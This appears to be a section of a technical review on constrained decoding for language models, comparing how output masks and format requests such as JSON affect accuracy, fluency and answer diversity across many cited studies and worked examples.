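
Kurt found that, with better prompts, structured output from Llama 3 8B slightly outscored unstructured output on all three tasks, by 78% to 77% on GSM8K, 77% to 73% on Last Letter and 44% to 41% on Shuffled Objects. These results are better evidence that structure did no harm than that it helped. The largest difference, on Last Letter, amounts to six of 150 questions, and Kurt's schema for that task accepted only answers of exactly four capital letters, which gave the model a hint about the answer.

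*Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) independently re-tested Kurt's conclusion and confirmed it for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-4o-mini. On Shuffled Objects, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% with a JSON schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. However, the prose and JSON prompts necessarily requested different outputs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of the request.

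### Separating the request from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of the mask by running the same prompt with and without a mask. They tested ten models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they answered freely, 57.3% when asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask was also applied.

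Of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those 39, the effect was present even without the mask, so better sampling from the constrained distribution could recover only a small part of the loss for these models.

The format request may lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. About 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free reply to the same question, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Answers were most likely to go from right to wrong where the length changed most, whether the reply grew or shrank. This pattern was almost the same with and without the mask. It is a correlation, though, and harder questions might cause both large changes in length and more errors.

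Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when prompted to use a format. So structured output does not inherently reduce accuracy, although nobody outside the companies knows which part of the training removed the loss.

GPT-5.4 nano also provides the clearest case of a mask making answers less accurate. On competition mathematics, its score fell by less than 3 points when it was asked for XML, but by 59 points when a mask enforced XML. Its replies became much shorter, with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the calculation should have been. With the same prompt and grammar, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and the newer model scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 nano for structured output in JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

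### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues argue that under fair conditions a mask cannot reduce accuracy at all. Their proof fixes the prompt and the model's reasoning and considers only the final answer. Let y be the correct answer, and let α₁ to αₙ be the feasible masses along its tokens (the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step). Then:

accuracy with the mask = p(y) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ) ≥ p(y) = accuracy without the mask

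The inequality holds because no feasible mass exceeds 1, and accuracy rises if the mask removes any probability along the path to the correct answer. The argument has four conditions:

- The prompt is the same with and without the mask.
- The reasoning before the answer is the same.
- The format allows the correct answer.
- An answer that breaks the format counts as wrong.

A similar result holds for greedy decoding, which Nguyen and colleagues used in most of their tests. This is because a complete checker changes only invalid outputs, which would have counted as wrong anyway.

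The measured effect of a constraint on accuracy also depends on whether answers in the wrong format count as wrong. Suppose a model asked for JSON replies in prose 60% of the time and is right in 80% of those replies. In the other 40% it writes valid JSON and is right half the time. If prose counts as wrong, its accuracy is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If a person or a lenient program grades the prose too, its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%. If a mask forces every reply into JSON and half of those replies are still right, accuracy is 50%. The mask therefore raises accuracy by 30 points under the first scoring rule and lowers it by 18 points under the second.

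Different ways of scoring malformed replies help explain why the two papers' results differ. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from these replies and found that masking lowered accuracy slightly on average. Nguyen and colleagues counted them as wrong and found that masking matched or improved accuracy. Counting malformed replies as wrong is appropriate when the output goes to a program that crashes on malformed JSON, while recovering the answers comes closer to measuring what the model can work out.

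### Where the gains come from

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten of them solved problems, and the largest only extracted answers from the others' reasoning. The tasks were GSM8K, Last Letter, a harder version of Last Letter with eight names, and problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition.

They also distinguished format constraints, which require a JSON object but allow any text as the answer, from validity constraints, which also enforce a known fact about the answer, such as that it has four letters. The table shows accuracy on Last Letter when the models reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON.

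| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint changed little for most models because they already followed the format. The four-letter rule produced most of the gain, often by correcting an answer that didn't match the model's reasoning. In one reply, the model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With the rule, it had to write a fourth letter and produced "oyaa". On GSM8K, the corresponding rule mainly standardised numbers, for example turning 28.00 into 28.

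Some of the largest gains from masking reflect strict scoring. When Gemma 2 9B had to write its reasoning inside the JSON object, masking raised its GSM8K accuracy from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of its unmasked replies had parsed. Nguyen and colleagues rejected any reply that wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, though many programs would accept such replies. They acknowledge that anyone who accepts the fence when scoring must also allow it in the schema. Otherwise, the mask forbids answers that would have counted as correct, and the guarantee no longer applies.

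In a small experiment, forbidding the expected answers lowered accuracy. Models were prompted to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words left the accuracy of Qwen3-4B at 92.6%. When the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell to 83.4%.

A format rule can also restrict content by accident. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used for mathematics banned the signs < and > inside the reasoning, so a model could not use them to write an inequality.

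Constraining the reasoning itself had mixed effects. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 81.9% to 84.3% for Qwen3.5-27B but fell from 62.2% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. The proof doesn't cover this case, because constraining the reasoning can exclude steps that would have led to the right answer.

### No harm compared with what?

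The guarantee for masking is relative to the accuracy of the unconstrained model, which can be low. In the five-bit example, the valid strings are `00000` and the 16 that start with 1. The table shows the accuracy when `00000` is the only wrong answer among them and when it is the only right one.

| Right answers | Unconstrained | Masked | Exact conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 strings that start with 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
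| Only `00000` | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

In the first case, masking leaves accuracy unchanged because all the probability it takes from invalid strings goes to the one wrong answer. Exact conditioning raises accuracy to 0.94. The theorem and the distortion described in earlier sections are therefore compatible, since masking can meet the guarantee and still be 44 points less accurate than exact conditioning with the same model and rule.

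In the second case, the same distortion happens to favour the right answer, so masking is much more accurate than exact conditioning. Exact conditioning multiplies the accuracy by 1/p(E), here 32/17, whichever strings are right. The effect of masking depends on whether the right answers lie on paths where the model would have broken the rule without the mask.

### Forced tokens become context

A mask also affects later tokens that it doesn't restrict, because the model conditions on all the preceding text, including tokens it would not have chosen without the mask. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a JSON object with only an answer field. The masked model answered 27, the result of the first step (81 ÷ 3), instead of 14. The format required the answer immediately after the opening brace and field name, which left no room for the remaining steps.

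The wording of a forced field name can matter too. Le gave seven models a JSON schema with a reasoning field and an answer field, and changed only the name of the reasoning field. One name was the neutral `steps`, and the other was an instruction: "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The mask forced the model to write the instruction before the reasoning, while the prompt still described a field called `steps`.

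On GSM8K, the longer name raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.3% to 89.1% but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.5% to 48.5%. Accuracy rose for five models and fell for two, and all seven changes were statistically significant. On MATH500, the only two significant changes were drops in accuracy.

A mismatch between the prompt and the mask may explain part of the harm. When the prompt also used the long name, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68.5%, well above its score with the neutral name. The effects also depend on the sampling method. For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer name raised the GSM8K score by 6 points under greedy decoding but lowered it by 13 at a temperature of 0.8. Le did not test the models without a mask, so the experiment measures the effect of the wording, not of masking.

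### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If the format leaves no room for intermediate steps, letting the model reason before the mask applies can help. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. If the only valid outputs are "yes" and "no", the model must compute the answer in a single step. In one step, a network with a fixed number of layers can compute only what certain shallow circuits can, and most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph.

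If the grammar allows intermediate steps before the answer, a network of this kind can solve the problem by writing out the computation. The proof of the limit covers only grammars with a finite number of valid outputs. The limit also doesn't depend on the mask, since an unconstrained model that answers in one word faces it too.

CRANE switches the mask on and off within a single reply. The prompt and its examples teach the model to put mathematical expressions between the delimiters `<<` and `>>`. The model writes freely until it produces the opening delimiter, and the grammar then applies until the closing one. This can happen any number of times in a reply, so intermediate expressions also follow the grammar.

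Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems in which variables replace the numbers and the answer is a formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 27% right when it answered directly without a mask, 29% when it answered directly with a mask, 29% when it reasoned first without a mask, and 38% with CRANE. Across nine models, masking a direct answer changed accuracy by between −1 and 5 points, and CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than unmasked reasoning.

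The comparison suggests that leaving out the working reduced these models' accuracy more than the mask did. On FOLIO, where models translate English arguments into formal logic, the strict grammar already allowed reasoning in comments. Llama-3.1-8B was 39.4% accurate there with masking throughout, compared with 32.0% for free reasoning, largely because more of its formulas compiled. CRANE reached 46.3%, but it can't guarantee that every reply is usable. On GSM-Symbolic, 6% of the formulas from Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed to parse with CRANE, compared with 1% under full masking.

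Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned decoding, which uses two passes. The model first writes an unconstrained draft, then writes the final output under the mask with the draft in its context. In the algebra example, the draft contains the solution, so the model gives almost all the probability to 14 when it reaches the answer field. The draft also makes the format's tokens more likely, which lowers the projection tax.

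On GSM8K with a strict JSON format, drafting raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0% and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 49.4% to 73.9%. Average accuracy over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. The baseline was ordinary masking from the first token, and answers counted only if they were both valid and correct. Drafting requires extra computation. It also lets the model reason before it answers and raises the feasible mass, and these results don't separate the two effects.

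Other experiments suggest that constraints lower accuracy by affecting the reasoning. On Last Letter, Nguyen and colleagues kept the first pass identical and tested masking only in the second, with a mask that included the four-letter rule. Masking raised accuracy by about 1 to 3 points when the answer was in JSON and by up to about 6 when it was in plain text. Lee and colleagues found that adding a second pass for formatting significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened them in only 2.

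In the same study, letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying (extended thinking) removed most of the gap between free and formatted answers on reasoning tasks, but it made 11 of the 72 combinations significantly worse.

### Checkers that reject correct programs

For program code, the condition that fails most often is that the mask must allow the correct answer. Biagiola and colleagues tested a TypeScript type checker that rejects some valid programs. For example, it doesn't support imports, user-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the file. Without a mask, Gemma-2-2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them.

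One task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. The unmasked model called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which is legal in TypeScript. Under the mask, the model could write `is` but not the rest of the name, because the function had not been defined yet. It completed the word as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself after a forced choice like this until it ran out of time.

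The study covered six models and two sets of programming tasks at three temperatures. Programs generated without the mask passed the tests significantly more often in 22 of 24 comparisons. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the mask and 72.3% with it. Its programs compiled 90.9% of the time with the mask and 98.1% without it. Timeouts and token limits affected 3.5% of the masked programs, so they explain at most about a third of the gap in solved problems.

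Biagiola and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach two models to write programs that the checker accepts. The reward depended only on whether a program passed the checker, not on whether it worked. Training raised Qwen2.5-32B's masked accuracy on HumanEval by 5.3 points, to about 77%, while its unmasked accuracy stayed near 82%. For Gemma-2-2B, the gap between masked and unmasked accuracy disappeared, mainly because unmasked accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

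Experiments on TOML, a configuration format simple enough for a complete checker, were designed to isolate the effect of completeness. Masking with the complete checker improved correctness by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Removing features from the checker reduced correctness by as much as 97% compared with the complete version.

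## Effects on fluency

An output can satisfy a constraint, contain the right answer and still read badly. Most of the studies below measure fluency with perplexity, which takes little computation but can give broken text a better score than good text.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

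PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually treat lower perplexity as a sign of fluency.

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so an isolated fault has little effect on it in a long text. If every token in a ten-token text has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If a constraint replaces one of those tokens with one that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity rises to 4.7. In a 100-token text, the same replacement raises it only to 2.2, though a reader would notice the odd word in both.

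The probabilities used to compute perplexity can come from the model that wrote the text, run without its constraint. This base-model perplexity reflects how likely the unconstrained model would be to write the same text. A separate scoring model can also provide the probabilities, which allows comparisons between different generators, but it assigns lower perplexity to text that resembles its training data. Perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable.

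### How a constraint makes text awkward

When a mask forces a token to which the model assigned a very low probability, the model has to continue from a context that was rare in its training data, and the rest of the text can be less fluent.

The model may also avoid the unlikely token for as long as the rule allows. Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) call one result of this the "infinite repetition trap" in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax*. If a pattern requires the second word to be "cat", but "cat" is unlikely to follow the first word, the model can keep adding letters to the first word, which the mask also allows, until it reaches the length limit.

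A similar delay occurs when a required word may appear anywhere in the text. The mask blocks only the end token, so the model can write its usual text and then have to attach the missing word at the end. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) found a related problem in grid beam search, using Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and 400 sets of related words that each text had to include. The search tended to place the easy words first and the hard ones later. The experiment measured the order of the required words, not how awkward the sentences were.

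Lookahead can reduce the delay only if its estimate of what comes next takes the context into account. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a standard hidden Markov model predicted almost the same next words whether a sentence was about firing a coach or firing an employee. Their version, which uses the language model's representation of the text, correctly made "season" and "game" more likely after "coach".

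### Required words and patterns

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared the fluency of text generated under two rules meant to counter gender stereotypes. GPT-2 Large completed prompts such as "The nurse was" for 20 occupations, using Ctrl-G, a decoder that combines an automaton for the rule with a hidden Markov model for lookahead. One rule required a word from either of two lists, ten "agentic" adjectives such as "confident" or ten "communal" ones such as "caring". The other required a word from each list. The model generated 10,000 sentences under each rule.

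Mean perplexity was 20.3 when either kind of word was enough and 29.5 when the sentence needed both, a difference of about half a bit per token. A second adjective makes up a large part of a sentence of only 8 to 15 words, so the increase per token would probably be smaller in a longer text. Mahesh did not run GPT-2 Large without a rule, so the effect of the first adjective is unknown.

The study computed all perplexities with GPT-2 Large, which is the base model for Ctrl-G but not for the other models. GPT-4o's text had a perplexity of about 65 and Llama-3.3 70B's had 110.9, but these models probably did not write less fluently than GPT-2. Ctrl-G had an advantage because it used beam search to find sentences to which GPT-2 Large assigns high probability. Mahesh's abstract describes Ctrl-G's fluency as severely reduced, but even under the stricter rule its perplexity was lower than the 67.8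 of the fine-tuned model that the paper favours.

Kim and colleagues tested a wider range of rules, mainly on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. They used 110 patterns for English text, such as a given word in second position or two given words with exactly three words between them. They measured perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate fluency out of 100.

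The hard constraint was DINGO, a decoder that rules out any choice that would make the pattern impossible to match. Applied to the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, it satisfied nearly all the patterns but raised perplexity from 23.9 to 222.8, and the judge rated the results at about 4 out of 100. The increase in perplexity is equivalent to 3.2 bits per token, far more than a few forced words could add to a 64-token text, so the surrounding text must have deteriorated too.

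This collapse in fluency probably comes mostly from how the decoder enforces the rules, rather than from how difficult the rules are. One group of patterns required only that a word of a certain length, from one to ten letters, appear somewhere in the text. Most English passages of 64 tokens already contain words of most of these lengths, so an exact sampler would have had little to change. The perplexity for this group was still 217.7.

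Kim and colleagues' own method, Diffinity, is gentler. At each refinement step, it computes the probability that the current draft will become a text that fits the pattern, then nudges the draft to raise that probability. With PLAID, a weaker diffusion model, Diffinity satisfied the patterns 92.9% of the time. Perplexity barely changed, from 61.6 without a constraint to 60.0 with one, but the judge's rating fell from 46.0 to 35.8. Kim and colleagues call this loss relatively low, though it is more than a fifth of the original score. Because the two methods ran on different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of gentler enforcement.

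They also tested ordinary left-to-right masking with GPT-2 Large. Perplexity and fluency in the table cover only the texts that satisfied the rule.

| Rule | Texts that satisfied it | Perplexity | Judged fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given word at a set position from the start | 43.5% | 401.7 | 30.9 |
| Given word at a set position from the end | 17.5% | 70.3 | 31.9 |
| Two given words anywhere | 3.2% | 69.7 | 40.9 |
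| One word of a given length | 89.5% | 125.0 | 44.2 |

Most failures came from the repetition trap. For the rule requiring two words anywhere in the text, the scores cover only about 13 of 400 texts, probably those in which the words happened to fit. Forcing a word near the start gave a perplexity almost six times as high as forcing one near the end, but the judge rated the two groups of texts about equally.

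### A style score that failed

Soft constraints can damage fluency too. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, tried to give TinyLlama-1.1B the style of *Don Quixote*, news headlines or scientific abstracts. An n-gram model estimated each token's probability from how often it occurs in the chosen texts, both overall and after the previous one or two tokens. At each step, Ahmed's method added the logarithms of these probabilities, multiplied by a weight λ, to the language model's logits.

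With *Don Quixote*, the average base-model perplexity over 20 prompts was 43.4 without the style score and 21.1 at a λ of 0.1, but it exceeded 1,500 at 0.8 and 2,400 at 0.9. Perplexity reached about 27,000 for news headlines, and for scientific abstracts it was already above 6,000 at a λ of 0.15. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and altered next-token distributions never averaged more than 0.064 bits per step. Fluency can therefore collapse even when the average shift is small, because one different token changes the context for all later tokens.

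Ahmed blames the collapse on the n-gram model's short context, which favours words that fit the last two tokens but not the passage. The printed formula suggests another cause. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a program that followed the formula would lower the logit of every token in the n-gram tables, the vocabulary it was supposed to promote, and leave all other tokens unchanged. At a λ of 1, a token with probability 0.1 in all three tables would lose 2.3 from its logit, making it ten times less likely relative to an unlisted token. Consistent with this, the share of generated tokens that were common in the news headlines fell from 83% to 45% as λ rose from 0 to 0.9. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against style scores that raise the logits of the intended words.

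The averages may also depend on a few extreme texts. At λ = 0, the average perplexity is 43.4, but Ahmed prints a sample with a perplexity of 1.9. If nineteen of the twenty texts scored 2, a single text with a perplexity of 830 would produce that average. The apparent improvement at λ = 0.1 could come from one or two prompts.

Asking for the style of *Don Quixote* in the prompt lowered the average perplexity to 7.6 and matched the book's style better than any value of λ did.

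### OPAD's perplexity

Zhu and colleagues also used GPT-2 to score Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies to the dialogue prompts under eight methods. One of these, OPAD, amplifies the effect of a principle in the prompt.

| Method | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| OPAD | 12.5 |
| Linear Alignment | 13.1 |
| Principle in the prompt | 14.4 |
| No principle | 14.9 |
| PPO | 15.2 |
| Best-of-16 | 20.0 |
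| Self-contrastive decoding | 27.0 |
| DPO | 27.5 |

OPAD has the lowest perplexity even though it moves further from the base distribution than prompting does. This is possible because perplexity is computed from GPT-2's probabilities rather than Mistral's. Under the dialogue principle, responses should include explanations and background information, and GPT-2 may assign high probability to this kind of standard expository prose.

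Base-model perplexity can fall even as the output distribution diverges further from the base model's, as when greedy decoding replaces sampling. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, always choosing the first lowers the perplexity from 2.8 to 2 but raises the KL divergence from zero to 1 bit. Perplexity rises only if a constraint shifts probability toward tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

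The decoding rule may explain part of the gap between best-of-16 and OPAD. Best-of-16 has to sample to get 16 different replies, and sampled text is usually less predictable than the greedy output that OPAD produces. The high score for self-contrastive decoding is harder to explain, since its example replies in the paper's appendix read fluently.

### When perplexity misleads

The sample from Linear Alignment in the same appendix ends by repeating one sentence about alcohol addiction several times. Repetition makes text easy to predict, so loops like this may partly explain the method's low perplexity of 13.1. A reply from ordinary principle prompting on a different dataset also loops. Repetition is less likely to explain OPAD's score, because OPAD's share of distinct word pairs (see the next section) is about the same as ordinary prompting's.

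Ahmed's samples show the same problem. At a λ of 0.4, the model repeats a passage about the feeling of rain on skin, and the text has a perplexity of 1.4, lower than the 1.9 of the coherent story it wrote without a style score. Kim and colleagues found ten texts of repeated phrases with a perplexity of 19.6 and a fluency rating of 1 out of 100. When they strengthened Diffinity's guidance from 1.0 to 2.5, perplexity improved from 73.6 to 60.0, but judged fluency worsened from 39.4 to 35.8.

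Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues tested the metric in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). They used prompts, fine-tuning and three kinds of activation steering, which alters a network's internal activations, to make eight models write about 60 concepts. A large language model rated fluency from 0 to 2, and human raters gave the same score for 1,004 of 1,188 texts.

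Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero. One text that only repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.3. The question had the higher perplexity because it pairs words that rarely occur together and is too short to provide much context.

Text can also be too predictable without repeating itself. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human writing had a GPT-2 perplexity of 23.7, compared with 9.0 for the output of a Mistral-7B model trained to make AI text sound human. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that AI rewrites of personal stories lowered perplexity from 22.8 to between 17.7 and 21.8, depending on the model. Most values in the OPAD table are already below those for human writing, so a further drop from 14.9 to 12.5 may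 not be an improvement. This comparison is rough because the texts are of different kinds.

### Better measures

In Macocco and colleagues' experiments, the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was the best predictor of fluency among measures that take little compute. Its rank correlation with the judge's ratings was 0.81. It worked well partly because the failures were mostly repetition, and the researchers doubt it would detect subtler damage. The ratio also tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur, so it is better suited to comparing texts of similar length.

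Other researchers combine measures. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity together with vocabulary variety and the share of repeated four-word sequences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares the share of distinct word pairs and divides the result by the logarithm of the perplexity. For the two carrot texts, this gives about 0.02 for the repetition and 0.26 for the question, ranking them correctly.

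None of these formulas can detect when a required word is in an absurd place in a grammatical sentence. Detecting this requires a human reader or a model whose ratings researchers have checked against human ratings.

### Which constraints reduce fluency

Prompt instructions have the best record of preserving fluency. In Macocco and colleagues' study, prompting and fine-tuning introduced a concept with little loss of fluency. When activation steering succeeded on base models, it often made them repeat the concept over and over. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent under steering, but mainly because it had little effect on them. However, prompting and fine-tuning were less effective than steering at removing toxic language.

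OPAD is unlikely to seriously reduce fluency at moderate strength, because its replies have low perplexity and it wins against ordinary prompting. However, Zhu and colleagues' judge compared the overall quality of replies and did not rate fluency separately.

Hard rules about particular words or positions reduce fluency most clearly, but the evidence comes from GPT-2 and diffusion models, which are much weaker than current chatbots. It is also weak evidence about ordinary JSON schemas, where the mask fixes the punctuation and field names but usually leaves the wording of text fields free. Kim and colleagues also tested 70 JSON patterns but did not have the judge rate the fluency of those outputs.

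## Effects on diversity

Variety matters when many answers are acceptable, as with story ideas, survey responses or software test inputs, but not when a program needs the one correct date from an invoice. A mask can reduce variety, but so can the wording of the request, the layout of the prompt or the model's training.

### What the measures count

Entropy measures how unpredictable a draw from a distribution is:

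H(a) = −Σ a(x) × log a(x)

Raising 2 to the entropy in bits gives the effective number of equally likely outcomes, so 3 bits correspond to a choice among eight. The outcomes can be next tokens or whole outputs.

Distinct-n measures repeated wording in a set of texts by counting the different sequences of n consecutive words or characters. Some papers report the count, while others divide it by the total number of sequences.

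Researchers measure variety across samples by sending the same prompt many times and comparing the replies. They can count the different answers or calculate the average distance between the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each reply's meaning.

Distinct-2 share and entropy over replies can rank two models in opposite order. A model that always returns the same sentence, with no repeated word pair, has the highest possible distinct-2 share but zero entropy. A model that picks at random from a thousand texts, each repeating a different word a hundred times, has an entropy of about 10 bits but a distinct-2 share of only about 0.01.

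### Masking can lower or raise entropy

In the five-bit example, masking lowers the entropy of the outputs from 5 bits to 3.00 bits. The exact conditional distribution gives all 17 valid strings equal probability, so its entropy is log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. A loss of 0.91 bits is unavoidable, but masking loses 2.00 bits. The effective number of outputs is 8 under masking and 17 under the exact conditional distribution.

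Removing a dominant token can increase entropy at a single step. Suppose a forbidden token has probability 0.90 and two allowed tokens have 0.05 each. The entropy is 0.57 bits before masking. After masking, the two allowed tokens have probability 0.5 each, and the entropy is 1 bit.

Masking can produce more entropy than exact conditioning. In the earlier example where only `aa` and `ba` are valid, masking returns `aa` 90% of the time, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, while exact conditioning returns it 8.3% of the time, with an entropy of 0.41 bits. Masking has slightly higher entropy even though it mostly returns the string that exact conditioning rarely returns. Entropy alone therefore does not show whether a decoder has preserved the model's relative probabilities for valid strings.

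### Asking for JSON

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, tested whether a format changes a model's choice among equally good answers. The test used no mask and had 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", which each model answered four times. In one condition, the prompt asked for a one-word reply, and in another, it asked for a JSON object with the answer in a field called "word".

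The main measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of an answer's share among the other 43 models' answers. An answer given in half of the others' replies scores 1 bit, and one given in a quarter scores 2 bits. The mean fell from 1.80 bits in ordinary chat to 1.58 in JSON, equivalent to an answer's share rising from 29% to 33%. On "Pick a word", the most common answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% to 64% of replies, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

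Requesting JSON mostly made answers that were already common in chat more common. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and less than 4% of the JSON answers were words that had never appeared in chat. Only six models had individually significant changes, all towards the common answers. The largest change was in DeepSeek-V3.2, whose surprisal fell from 2.63 to 1.32 bits.

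This is mainly a loss of variety between models. The number of different answers a model gave, divided by the number of samples, fell only from 0.42 to 0.39. When asked for a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra answered "mango" in all 20 chat samples and "apple" in all 20 JSON samples. Its observed entropy was zero both times, but its JSON answer was more conventional. Surprisal can also rise for a model whose own answers hardly change, because the other models converge on a different answer.

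XML lowered surprisal about as much as JSON, but YAML and CSV had no significant effect across the full set of prompts, and plain square brackets raised it by 0.13 bits. This suggests that using a data format is not enough by itself to narrow the answers. Parikh suspects that the main cause is training models to call tools, which they usually do in JSON or XML. But "serendipity" also rose to 65% in YAML and 52% in CSV, so the text from which models first learn these formats may contribute. The study used only one wording for each format, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the exact request.

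A further test added enforcement of the JSON schema to the same request for the 36 models whose providers supported it. Mean surprisal in this group was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 with the request alone and 1.53 with enforcement added. The request lowered surprisal by about 0.22 bits, and enforcement lowered it by only 0.03 more. Nearly all of the drop occurred before enforcement ruled out any tokens, so it must come from how the models respond to the requested format.

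The masking formula also predicts a small effect here, because the schema fixes the braces and the field name but accepts any word as the answer. Once the model has written the opening quotation mark, the mask leaves the odds between "mango" and "apple" unchanged. This experiment is therefore weak evidence about grammars that restrict the answer itself. Providers also enforce schemas in different ways, so the average of 0.03 bits is more informative than the result for any one model.

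### Chat templates

Software wraps even an ordinary request to a chat model in a template, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Like a principle in the prompt, the template changes the context from which the model computes its probabilities, without ruling out any tokens.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared full templates with the bare instruction for five open models on nine tasks. For questions and stories, the researchers generated ten replies to each of 512 prompts and measured the average embedding distance between replies to the same prompt. For requests such as "generate a random news", they generated 1,024 replies and measured the entropy of the topics. The bare instruction produced more variety in 41 of the 45 model-task combinations. For example, when Llama 3 8B completed short everyday stories, the average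 distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

The template also lowered the entropy of the next-token distribution during the first 50 tokens. Raising the temperature increased variety less with a template than without one. Explicitly asking for creativity did not eliminate the difference on most tasks.

Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Plain-text user and assistant labels allowed more variety, but still much less than the instruction alone, so the conversation layout seems to matter as well as the particular tokens.

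Some of the extra variety may come from worse replies. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template. It solved 39% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems when they kept the template and 24% when they removed it. On general questions, a reward model also scored the templated replies higher, even when comparing the best of 32 samples from each condition.

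Another version of the model was trained on the same data without a template, so its prompts had the same form in training and in use. It solved 44% of the arithmetic problems, and its replies were more varied than the templated model's on eight of the nine tasks, but it solved fewer programming problems (13% compared with 16%). This comparison is better evidence that variety need not reduce accuracy, because it does not rely on prompting a model in an unfamiliar form.

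### Restoring variety under a grammar

A grammar can permit many kinds of output that a model almost never writes. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* measured this with patterns for email addresses and web colour codes. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 1,000 masked samples for each pattern. The samples visited 19% of the states in the email pattern's automaton and 17% in the colour pattern's. None of the addresses used quotation marks before the @ sign, and none of the colours used hue-saturation-lightness notation, though the patterns allowed both.

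Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the shares only to 23% and 32%. The paper did not compare masking with exact conditioning, so the low coverage may reflect the model's preference for common forms, which exact conditioning would have kept.

In addition to the mask, the paper's method adds a bonus to token logits based on how often earlier outputs have moved between each pair of automaton states. Tokens that lead along rarely used paths get larger bonuses. The method scales the bonus to the range of the allowed logits and reduces it if the current output has already visited the same states many times. Without this reduction, the model got stuck in loops, such as writing a colour code with an endless decimal. Because the bonus depends on previous outputs, the samples are no longer independent draws from one fixed distribution.

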